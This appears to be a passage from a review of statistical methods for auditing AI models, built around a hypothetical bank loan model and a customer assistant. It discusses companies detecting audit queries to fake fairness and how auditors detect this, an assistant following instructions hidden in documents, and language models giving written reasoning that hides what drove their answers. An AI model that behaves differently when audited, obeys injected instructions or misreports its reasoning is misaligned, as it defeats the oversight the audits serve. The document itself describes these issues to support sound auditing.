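*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, measures the trade-off between finding real effects and avoiding false alarms by simulating studies with 20 outcomes, of which three have real effects. Uncorrected tests found 2.43 of the three on average, compared with 1.54 for Benjamini-Hochberg and 1.27 for Bonferroni. But 58 percent of the uncorrected studies had at least one false alarm, compared with 11 percent for Benjamini-Hochberg and 4 percent for Bonferroni.

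In an audit, a false alarm may take a few days to check, while a missed fault can affect thousands of applicants. Screening at the 5 percent level and then retesting every alarm on new loans at the 1 percent level therefore makes sense. A sound result has a 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 chance of failing both tests, the same as with Bonferroni. With about 6,700 new loans to women, the second test would have an 80 percent chance of confirming the fault, so the auditor would find it about 60 percent of the time instead of 15 percent. The bank makes 17,000 loans a year to women, so it has enough data. The auditor should also report how many tests they ran, including those that found nothing.

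### How many people a test needs

A test that finds no bias is informative only if it would probably have found some. To compare two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 percent chance of detection. For approval rates of 55 and 50 percent, the formula gives about 1,560 people per group. With the Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests, it gives about 3,700.

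With 100 people, 50 in each group, the chance of detecting the same gap is only about 8 percent. Even if the approval rates in the sample were identical, the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about −20 to +20 percentage points, so "no bias found" would be accurate but almost uninformative.

Comparing error rates requires even more people, because each rate is calculated only from those with the relevant outcome. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of clinical risk models, 8,000 patients per group gave a 73 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap. The median subgroup in the audit's data had 308 patients, and the smallest, black patients without insurance, had 30.

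Some subgroups are too small for any result to be significant, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates where this limit lies. For example, the loan bank refuses 30 percent of applicants, so the probability that it refuses both members of a two-person subgroup by chance is 9 percent. Even this worst possible outcome is not significant. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) suggests pooling data from several institutions. The bank could instead pool its own data from several years, if it has not changed the model in between.

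### Making the developer prove that a gap is small

In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the model is fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the choice of null hypothesis decides who bears the burden of proof. In equivalence testing, the null hypothesis is instead that the fairness gap is at least as large as an agreed tolerance, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it.

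In practice, the model passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, at 5 percent each. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points and the bank approves 72 percent of men and 68 percent of women:

| Applicants in each group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significance test | Equivalence test |
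|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −11 to 19 | No significant gap | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Significant gap | Insufficient information |
| 25,000 | 3.3 to 4.7 | Significant gap | Pass |

More data make this model more likely to fail the significance test, but also more likely to pass the equivalence test because its gap is within the tolerance. The model would fail if the whole interval were above five points.

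*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies these three verdicts to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, all of which failed. Drivers in mostly non-white postcodes paid $34 to $158 a year more than those in white postcodes with comparable risk, which exceeds the tolerance of about $18.50. A significance test would also have flagged every company, so the example does not show that equivalence testing catches more. The data are also limited to one driver profile and two controls, so legitimate factors could explain part of the gap.

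Their audit also shows that the formula used to calculate uncertainty can change the result. An insurer's software always quotes the same price for the same details, but the usual regression formulas assume random variation in the price. When Huang and Hooker tested whether a measure of local risk acted as a proxy for race, the usual formula gave no significant result for any of the 34 companies. Their corrected formula gave a significant result for all of them, and for 16 the effect also exceeded their threshold. The loan model is also deterministic, so an auditor who uses regression to control for applicants' debts should check which formula the regression software applies.

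The "insufficient information" verdict is useful because results close to a threshold are fragile. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), changing only numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic, reversed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose interval included the threshold and none of the 43 whose interval did not. Some equivalence verdicts changed in both groups, so auditors should record the settings they used.

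The main objection to equivalence testing is the amount of data it can require. If the true gap is zero, the loan bank needs about 1,400 applicants per group for an 80 percent chance of passing. If the gap is four points, it needs about 26,000 per group for the same chance, slightly more than apply in a year. The data requirement is a burden for small lenders, but it also gives the bank a reason to reduce the gap well below the tolerance.

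If a model has to pass every criterion to get a favourable opinion, the auditor does not need to correct for multiple tests. Schultzberg (2026) makes this argument about product experiments at Spotify in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*. A bad model gets a favourable opinion only if it passes every criterion, so adding criteria cannot make that more likely. But adding criteria also makes it harder for a good model to pass. With ten independent criteria and an 80 percent chance of passing each, a good model has only an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80 percent requires about a 98 percent chance of passing each criterion, which takes roughly twice as much data.

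### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

A bank that monitors its model will want to look at the results every week, but ordinary p-values are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Another simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* checked the data up to 100 times per study and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. This raised a false alarm in 37.6 percent of studies with no real effect.

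Testing by betting avoids this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and looks at applicants in pairs, one from group A and one from group B. Before each pair, the auditor chooses a stake λ, a share of the current money, to bet that the bank will favour A. The money is then multiplied by:

1 + λ × (A's result − B's result)

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With a stake of 0.2, the money grows by 20 percent if the bank approves only A and shrinks by 20 percent if it approves only B. If it approves both or neither, the amount of money stays the same.

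If the approval rates are equal, this is a fair game, so the auditor's money does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game continues or how often the auditor checks. So the auditor can raise the alarm at $20 with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

With approval rates of 72 and 60 percent, and the best possible stake, the money would reach $20 after roughly 190 pairs. With rates of 72 and 68 percent, it would take about 1,600 pairs, because a gap one third as large needs almost nine times as much data. The auditor does not know the best stake beforehand, but can adjust it after each pair.

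Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tested this method on models trained on credit-default and US census data. Among people with the same outcome, the credit model's average predictions differed by 3.4 percentage points between those with and without a university education. For the census model, the gap between the groups compared was nine points. The researchers made fair versions of both models by adding the gap to the lower group's predictions, then ran each test 300 times on the fair and unfair versions.

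They compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Repeating this test on each new batch of data without correction led to far too many false alarms. Halving the threshold for each new batch fixed that but made the test slow to detect the unfair models. Betting kept false alarms within the limit and was almost always the fastest method at any given false-alarm rate. When they replaced a fair census model with an unfair one after 400 steps, betting still respected the limit, while the permutation test sometimes exceeded it even with the lower thresholds.

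The experiment is good evidence against repeating ordinary tests, but it did not compare betting with other sequential methods. Betting is also less likely to detect a real effect than a single test planned for a fixed sample. In simulations from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a fixed test with 200 people per group found a real effect 52 percent of the time, while betting had found it by that sample size in 17 to 21 percent of studies.

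Small gaps remain difficult for any sequential test. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) used a related method with a tolerance of five points. The method detected gaps of 17 points in approval rates after about 200 queries on average. For gaps of about eight points in detection rates, 70 to 80 percent of runs ended without a verdict. A fixed test was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because it used all 3,362 records from which the researchers had calculated the right answer.

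The loan bank could monitor approval rates by betting from the first day, but not default rates, which take a year to observe.

### When one category costs another

Improving a model in one category can make it worse in another. For example, noise added to protect privacy distorts results most for small groups. Suppose the bank adds random noise of about ten defaults to each group's count before calculating default rates. This changes the rate by about 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 borrowers, but by about five points in a group of 200. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that training neural networks with differential privacy similarly reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. In a model that classified gender from photographs, it widened the existing accuracy gap between white and black faces.

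Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained an image classifier to withstand small malicious changes to its input images. Its accuracy under a strong attack rose from about 4 to 46 percent, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95 to 87 percent. A bank would have to decide whether such attacks are likely enough to justify more errors on honest applications.

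Explanations can leak private data. Reza Shokri and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations based on a model's gradients can help an attacker infer who was in its training data. The risk is more obvious if a bank explains why it refused a loan by describing a similar borrower it accepted, because an applicant in a small town might recognise that person.

These results mostly come from neural networks, so the loan model may behave differently. The auditor should rerun the bias tests after the bank adds privacy noise, and include the model's explanations in the privacy attacks. The final results for all six categories should come from the same version of the model. Otherwise the bank could pass the privacy tests with one version and the bias tests with another, even if no single version passes both.

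### What RAISE measures

RAISE is an attempt to score several properties at once. Nguyen and Do trained their three neural networks on the German Credit loan data and on data about income and hospital readmissions, and kept the networks' accuracy similar so that other differences would stand out. They used 21 measures in four dimensions: explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability, which covers computing costs and emissions. None of the measures covers privacy. They put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated a score for each dimension, and averaged the four scores into a "Responsibility Score".

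These are the results for German Credit:

| Network | Explainability | Fairness | Robustness | Sustainability | Overall | Overall without sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (simplest) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Tabular ResNet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Transformer | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The transformer has the best scores for explainability and fairness but the worst overall score, because it needs far more computing, which lowers its sustainability score. Few auditors would give sustainability the same weight as fairness in a lending decision, and without sustainability the transformer moves up to second place, close behind the leader. Its advantage in fairness is also specific to this dataset, since it was the least fair of the three models on the hospital data.

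The dimension scores depend on similar choices. The published fairness score averages four of the six fairness measures, and including the other two would lower the simplest network's score from 0.90 to 0.86. The sustainability measures are relative to the largest values in the comparison, so adding or removing another model can change a model's score. Nguyen and Do consider the separate scores more useful than the total.

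### From separate findings to one judgement

A single score lets managers track results over time and customers compare products, and fixed weights make it harder for an auditor to excuse a favoured client's failures. But a single score can also suggest more precision than the measurements have. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, point out that researchers have done less work on whether such metrics are robust and reliable.

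In a weighted average, high scores in some categories can also mask a serious weakness in another. Suppose one version of the loan model scores 90 out of 100 in five categories and 30 for bias, while another scores 75 in all six. With equal weights, the first version scores higher overall, by 80 to 75. The second scores higher if bias counts for more than a quarter of the total, but there is no statistical test for what the weight should be.

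A minimum standard for each category would reject the version that scores 30 for bias. But if the minimum were 60, it would also reject a score of 59 and accept a score of 61, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. It would also give the bank no credit for exceeding the minimum, and an average within a category could still hide a fault.

The third approach is to grade each finding by its materiality, including harm to applicants as well as to the bank. If new loans confirm that the model overstates women's risk, the findings might include:

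| Finding | Evidence | Consequence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal letters omit a principal reason | 12 of 300 letters | Roughly 300 to 1,000 unlawful letters a year | Major |
| Model overstates women's risk | 160 defaults predicted, 128 observed | Bank refuses some creditworthy women | Major |
| Source of one input is poorly documented | 1 of 25 inputs | No effect on decisions found | Minor |
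| Small income errors change decisions | 0.7% of applications, limit 1% | About 350 applicants a year | Criterion met |

Grading each fault is more informative than giving a score because the bank can see what to fix first. However, two auditors may grade the same fault differently, so they should define the grades before testing. They can sensibly combine methods by setting minimum standards for legal duties and serious harms, and grading everything else. An average is best kept for tracking one model over time.

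### Reasonable and limited assurance

The auditor also needs to state in the opinion how sure they are. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, both covered by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*. For one of these, reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. EU rules for audits of large online platforms, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), describe this as a high but not absolute level of confidence. Reasonable assurance does not correspond to a fixed figure such as 95 percent.

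For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk than for reasonable assurance. According to a guide to sustainability audits from the website ciferi, an auditor giving reasonable assurance states that the information meets the criteria, while one giving limited assurance states only that nothing found in the work suggests otherwise.

Such a negative statement can give readers almost no information. An auditor who compared 100 applicants could truthfully report finding no sign of bias, even though the test had only an 8 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap. At either level of assurance, the report should therefore state the smallest fault that each important test would probably have found.

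An audit can combine reasonable and limited assurance, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes an example report that does so. For the loan model, the auditor might give reasonable assurance on calibration and approval rates, because thousands of records can support it. Limited assurance is more realistic for security and privacy, because the failure of one attack doesn't mean a better one would fail.

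The board's examples also cover unfavourable outcomes. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor finds that the criteria are met except in stated respects. This would suit the loan model if its two major faults affect only women's risk estimates and the refusal letters. If the faults undermined the results as a whole, the conclusion would be adverse. If the bank had withheld the refusal letters, the auditor might have to disclaim any conclusion on explicability.

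## Independence, access and the power to require changes

An audit opinion alone does not make a model safer. The argument that audits reduce risk has four premises: the auditor can see enough to find the faults, is competent to recognise them, has no reason to overlook them, and someone with authority acts on the findings. If each premise held in 80 percent of audits, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 percent.

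### What the auditor can see

An auditor with query access can submit applications to the loan model and see the results. Other auditors also get documents, data or the model's inner workings. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that recent audits of the most advanced AI systems relied mainly on queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access is the least an informative audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. For most categories it is only a start:

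| Category | What queries allow | What the main tests also need |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological integrity | Very little | Raw loan records with dates, training code |
| Robustness | Changing inputs and rerunning the model | Actual defaults, to check calibration |
| Security | Attacks like a broker's | The decision trees, training code and edit logs |
| Privacy | Simple attacks on known borrowers | Training records, and a say in which ones the bank leaves out |
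| Explicability | Checking counterfactuals | Refusal letters, complaint files, the explanation method |
| Bias | Approval rates for test applications | Real applicants' groups and repayment outcomes |

Poor data can mislead an auditor even when access seems broad. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one for reoffending and one for health insurance coverage. In the first, the true gap between black and white people was seven percentage points. More than 10 percent of estimates based on data from 1,000 people got the direction of the gap wrong, as did 25 percent of those based on 500 people. Omitting an important input when querying the model could also mislead the auditor, but omitting minor ones made little difference.

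Summary tables that counted right and wrong predictions for each group gave surprisingly reliable answers, even after the researchers added noise for privacy, unless the noise was extreme or the sample small. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it investigated an algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare allowances. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But an auditor who sees only tables has to trust whoever compiled them and cannot examine anything they do not cover.

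Even full access is of little use if the records do not exist. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant records that answer concrete questions. For example, a bank can show which version of a model refused an applicant only if it logged the version at the time.

### Models that behave well only for the auditor

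*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor and the customers get the same model. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study the case of a company that recognises an auditor's queries and changes its answers to look fair. They note that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance. They also cite two research projects with Meta, one in which the data supplied was inconsistent and another in which an algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it. Such inconsistencies can have innocent causes, but an auditor who relied on queries alone would not have noticed them.

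A company could also pass the audit honestly and then change the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. They assume that the company must keep its answers for the audited cases, can change any others, and faces no further checks. It can then widen the gap in approval rates by at least:

(N − B) ÷ s

Here N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, B is the number of cases the auditor examined, and s is the size of the larger group. Last year the loan bank refused 7,000 of its 25,000 male applicants and approved 17,000 of its 25,000 female applicants, so N is 24,000. If the auditor examined 5,000 applications, the bank could add (24,000 − 5,000) ÷ 25,000, or 76 percentage points, to the existing four-point gap. With a random sample of 5,000, the auditor could normally measure the gap to within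 about 2.5 points, but only for the model that made those decisions.

No bank would turn away thousands of good customers to widen a gap, and the ordinary models in the paper's experiments could not reach the theoretical limit. The formula still shows that a bigger sample is the wrong remedy, because the auditor would have to examine 24,000 well-chosen applications to rule out this kind of change completely. Coming back unannounced to repeat the fingerprint and rescoring checks on the model in use would take much less work.

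An auditor who can only send queries needs outside information to detect false answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the answers with a second source that the company cannot manipulate. For the loan model, the auditor could collect decisions from 300 recent applicants and submit the same details through the bank's audit interface. If the bank falsified 1 percent of such answers, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. The paper keeps this test separate from the test for unfairness, because a company that hides discrimination needs a different legal response from one that discriminates without hiding it.

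Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest using cases whose right answers the auditor already knows. A company that falsifies its answers to look fair will get more of these cases wrong. Suppose the auditor sends a bank 500 applications from men and 500 from women. To hide a gap of four percentage points, the bank has to change 20 answers, which might pass for ordinary error. To hide a gap of 30 points, it has to change 150. The method therefore catches large deceptions more easily than small ones. It also works only if the cases stay secret, because a company that knows which answers the auditor would believe can choose ones that look both fair and honest.

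### Competence and New York's hiring audits

New York City has provided some of the best field evidence on mandatory audits. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which it began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor examine the tools every year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

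This is a narrow test. A tool that picked candidates at random would get excellent impact ratios but be useless for hiring. Even some auditors who have done this work say that it is not a full evaluation of a hiring tool (Gerchick et al., 2025).

Employers also judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is therefore exempt.

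For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing may have concluded that its tool is exempt. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Gerchick and colleagues looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a public audit.

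In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law, and DLA Piper summarises the results. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Both teams had the same access, so the difference must come from skill, effort or how strictly they read the law. Effort probably explains part of it, since the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. State auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department.

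### Who pays the auditor

The reviewers with the most independence often have the least access:

| Reviewer | Who pays | Usual access | Power over the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | The bank | Full | Can delay or restrict it, if managers support them |
| Internal auditors | The bank | Full | Report to the board |
| Outside audit firm | Usually the bank | Whatever the contract allows | Can give an unfavourable opinion or none |
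| Supervisor | Taxpayers, or fees from all banks | Can demand records | Can order changes within the law |
| Uninvited researchers | Universities, donors, newspapers | Queries, public records, leaks | Publicity |

*Can AI be Auditable?* notes that the public tends not to see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. But an outside firm may be no more independent than a validator if the bank chooses it, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, because a harsh opinion could cost the firm next year's fee. The notified bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems in the EU face a similar conflict because they charge the companies they assess. Researchers who audit without an invitation avoid this conflict but can face other pressure. Zaccour and colleagues mention that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, ended an investigation of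 Instagram's algorithm under pressure from Meta.

The strongest evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random half of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

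The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment. Checking a chimney is also simpler than auditing a model. Still, the arrangement would be easy to copy. A supervisor could assign the loan bank's auditor from a list, set the fee in advance, and have a second auditor repeat a few tests.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan's validators had access to a model and found faults in it, but the bank used it anyway. Its Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion that year on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs the case from nearly 90,000 documents.

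The office's limit for one-day value-at-risk, at the 95 percent level, was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. On 16 January 2012, new trades pushed both figures over their limits. A week later, the bank's chief executive and chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They had been told that, by then, a new model would reduce the office's figure by 44 percent.

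The analyst who had designed the new model worked with the traders and had never built a value-at-risk model before. There was a reasonable case for replacing the old model. According to the analyst, the bank's losses had not exceeded its value-at-risk on any day of the previous year, although with an accurate model they should do so on an average of 12 or 13 days a year. If these days are independent, the probability of a year without any is about three in a million for an accurate model.

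But the office also had a motive to prefer low numbers. The bank had told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs. In December, the head of the trading operation had proposed cutting them by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models.

The bank's Model Review Group found mathematical and operational problems in the new model. For example, the analyst had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand every day, which the reviewers called "error prone". They asked for plans to fix the problems, but nobody set deadlines and the office never completed the plans. The reviewers did little back-testing and did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, although the bank normally ran both side by side for several months. The head of trading had told the analyst to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". JPMorgan's own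 investigation found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

They approved the model on 30 January. For 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model put the office's value-at-risk at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one. The subcommittee found no other significant step to reduce the figure. Part of the drop came from a formula that mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look less volatile than it was.

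Someone recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but managers left it at $95 million. By the end of March, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion. On 6 April, the new model showed a value-at-risk of $68 million, well within the limit, while the old one would have shown $192 million. Another of the bank's models had estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year of severe stress, but the office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". JPMorgan went back to the old value-at-risk model in May.

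SR 11-7, with its restrictions on deficient models, had been in place for nine months when JPMorgan approved the new model. The bank's separate reviewers recorded the problems, but nobody was prepared to delay the approval until the office had fixed them. The OCC could have intervened, but it asked no questions at the time, although the bank had sent it copies of emails about the change.

Although the subcommittee concludes that the portfolio could not have tripled in size without the new model, managers had already raised one limit to accommodate the traders and might have done so again. If so, the main weakness was their willingness to raise any limit that constrained the traders, and better validation alone would not have prevented the losses.

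One case cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests some tests. The loan bank's auditor could list every model that validators approved with conditions in the past two years, and check whether each condition had a deadline and whether the bank met it. The auditor should also check whether the bank reconsidered its limits, such as the loan model's 10 percent cutoff, when a model changed.

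### Whether audits change models

An auditor can find problems without having the power to require fixes. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. It checked governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics, and found that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The nine were not a random sample, so the result does not show how common such faults are. The Court has strong legal rights of access and does not depend on ministries for fees, but it can only report to parliament and cannot order a ministry to change an algorithm.

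New York's law has a similar gap. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, such as failing to publish an audit, but the law does not require the employer to change or stop using a tool with poor results. The state comptroller's review may have more effect on the city's enforcement, because the department has agreed to most of its recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

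However, an agency can agree to a recommendation and then not carry it out. The New York City Comptroller, a separate office that audits city agencies, made 134 recommendations in the 2024 financial year, and agencies agreed to carry out 74 percent of them in full. By the time of the report, agencies had carried out about 58 percent of all recommendations made since January 2022. Most of the recommendations had nothing to do with AI, and recent ones may need more time, but the figures are a reason for auditors to follow up.

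The clearest evidence that an audit can change models comes from face analysis. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products that classify people's gender from photographs, and published the error rates for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the companies had released new versions, and their error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group.

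The three companies might have improved their products without the audit, since the comparison was not a randomised experiment. They may also have focused on doing well in a test they knew about. But the auditors had only query access and no authority over the companies, so publicity probably caused much of the improvement. It helped that the audit named each company and that anyone could understand the fault.

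Bank models rarely get that kind of attention, because most audit reports on them stay confidential. The auditor of the loan model could therefore agree on the follow-up before starting work: a named manager and a deadline for each major finding, a retest on new loans, and a report to the board if the bank misses a deadline. To retest the model's overstatement of women's risk, the bank would need roughly five months to make enough new loans and another year to learn their outcomes.

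## Generative models and agents

The loan model produces one number per application, and the bank learns within a year of making a loan whether the borrower defaulted. Generative models produce text, images or code, and agents also take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a record.

Suppose the bank adds an assistant to its website to answer borrowers' questions about their loans. The assistant runs on a language model that the bank rents from an AI company. The bank writes the assistant's instructions and connects it to 50 policy documents and to borrowers' accounts. The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month and can move a payment date by up to 30 days without anyone's approval.

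### Assumptions that fail

Validation depends on a defined use, but borrowers can ask the assistant anything, including whether to take out a second loan or stop paying a credit card. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list use beyond the approved purpose as a heightened risk of generative AI, because one language model can do many jobs. The auditor therefore needs a list of what the assistant should do and what it should refuse, and has to test both.

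The assistant's answers also have no later outcome to compare them with. There are many correct ways to tell a borrower that skipping May's payment will incur a fee, so someone has to check the answer against the bank's policy. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that the mistakes can be subtle, with the general trend right but the financial figures wrong.

The bank can keep a digital fingerprint of the loan model's file, but it never holds the language model's file, which the AI company may replace or update. Bank staff may also change the instructions or policy documents. Even if nothing changes, the same question can produce different answers, because language models usually choose words partly at random.

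Finally, the auditor can't examine the data behind the language model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of such data because there is so much of it. With a bought-in credit model, the bank could at least use its own default records instead, but it has no such substitute for the assistant.

### The six categories applied to the assistant

| Category | Carries over from the loan model | Needs changing | Has no counterpart |
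|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological integrity | Comparison with something simpler, such as a search page | Leakage checks | AUC and calibration |
| Robustness | Reruns with missing or wrong details | Drift tests, now on the topics of questions | A search of every plausible change to a form |
| Security | Adaptive attacks with a stated budget | The definition of a successful attack | Retraining on the bank's own computers |
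| Privacy | Checks on who can read the records | Canaries, now in customer accounts | Coin flips before training |
| Explicability | Tracing complaints to a named manager | Checks on the reasons given | Dividing credit among 25 fixed inputs |
| Bias | Comparing decisions between groups | Paired tests, now with repeated answers | Calibration within groups |

Leakage is harder to rule out because any test question published online may have been in the language model's training data. The auditor can write new questions based on recent calls and complaints. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe making the sample representative by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then grouping the texts and sampling from every group. Otherwise, the sample could include hundreds of questions about payment dates and miss the few about fraud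 or a borrower's death.

For security, the auditor should test the surrounding software as well as the language model, because the model may follow instructions hidden in a document. If a tester gets a bank's AI assistant to request another borrower's balance, the bank's account system should still reject the request, because the tester is logged in as someone else. The auditor can check this protection with ordinary software tests.

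The bank's borrowers' records are probably not in the language model's training data unless the bank customised the model with them. Leaks are more likely through the assistant's access to live accounts and through stored conversations. The auditor can put invented details in test accounts and look for them in other customers' conversations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also suggest searching for standard formats such as card numbers, though this would miss a sentence about someone's illness.

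When a borrower asks the assistant for its reasons, the reply is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. The auditor should instead check that the policy clause behind each answer exists and supports it, and that the bank logged the model version, instructions and documents in use at the time.

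To test for bias, the auditor can compare how often the assistant agrees to move a payment date for men and for women. For written advice, the auditor can send the same question in fluent and in broken English, 100 times each. If the assistant mentions the bank's hardship programme in 80 replies to the fluent version and 62 replies to the broken one, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 200. But the result applies only to that question, however many times the auditor sends it.

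### Repeated answers and related questions

Suppose the assistant always answers 80 percent of questions correctly and gets the other 20 percent right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 90 percent. The uncertainty in a test of its accuracy has two sources. One is the choice of questions, whose variance here is 0.04, and the other is the randomness of the answers, whose variance is 0.05. With n questions and k answers to each, the standard error is:

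√[(0.04 + 0.05 ÷ k) ÷ n]

| Test | Total answers | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 2.1 |
| 200 questions, ten times each | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 questions, once each | 2,000 | 0.7 |

Asking new questions measures overall accuracy better than repeating old ones. Repetition is useful for finding unreliable answers. If the assistant gets a question right half the time, it has an even chance of passing a single try but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten of ten tries.

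Errors also cluster when questions are related. Suppose the auditor writes ten questions about each of the 50 policy documents, and the assistant answers 460 of the 500 correctly, or 92 percent. If the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 89.6 to 94.4 percent. But if the assistant misreads a document, it may get most of the ten questions about it wrong. Like defaults in a recession, these errors are correlated, which makes the result less certain.

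If the correlation between any two results for the same document is 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, times as large, so the 500 questions provide about as much information as 135 independent ones. The interval widens to between 87.3 and 96.7 percent. If the criterion is an accuracy of at least 89 percent, the assistant passes under the naive calculation, but the corrected one is inconclusive. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic found that accounting for such clusters of related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests of language models.

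Agents' errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore score whole tasks as well as single steps.

### Language models as graders

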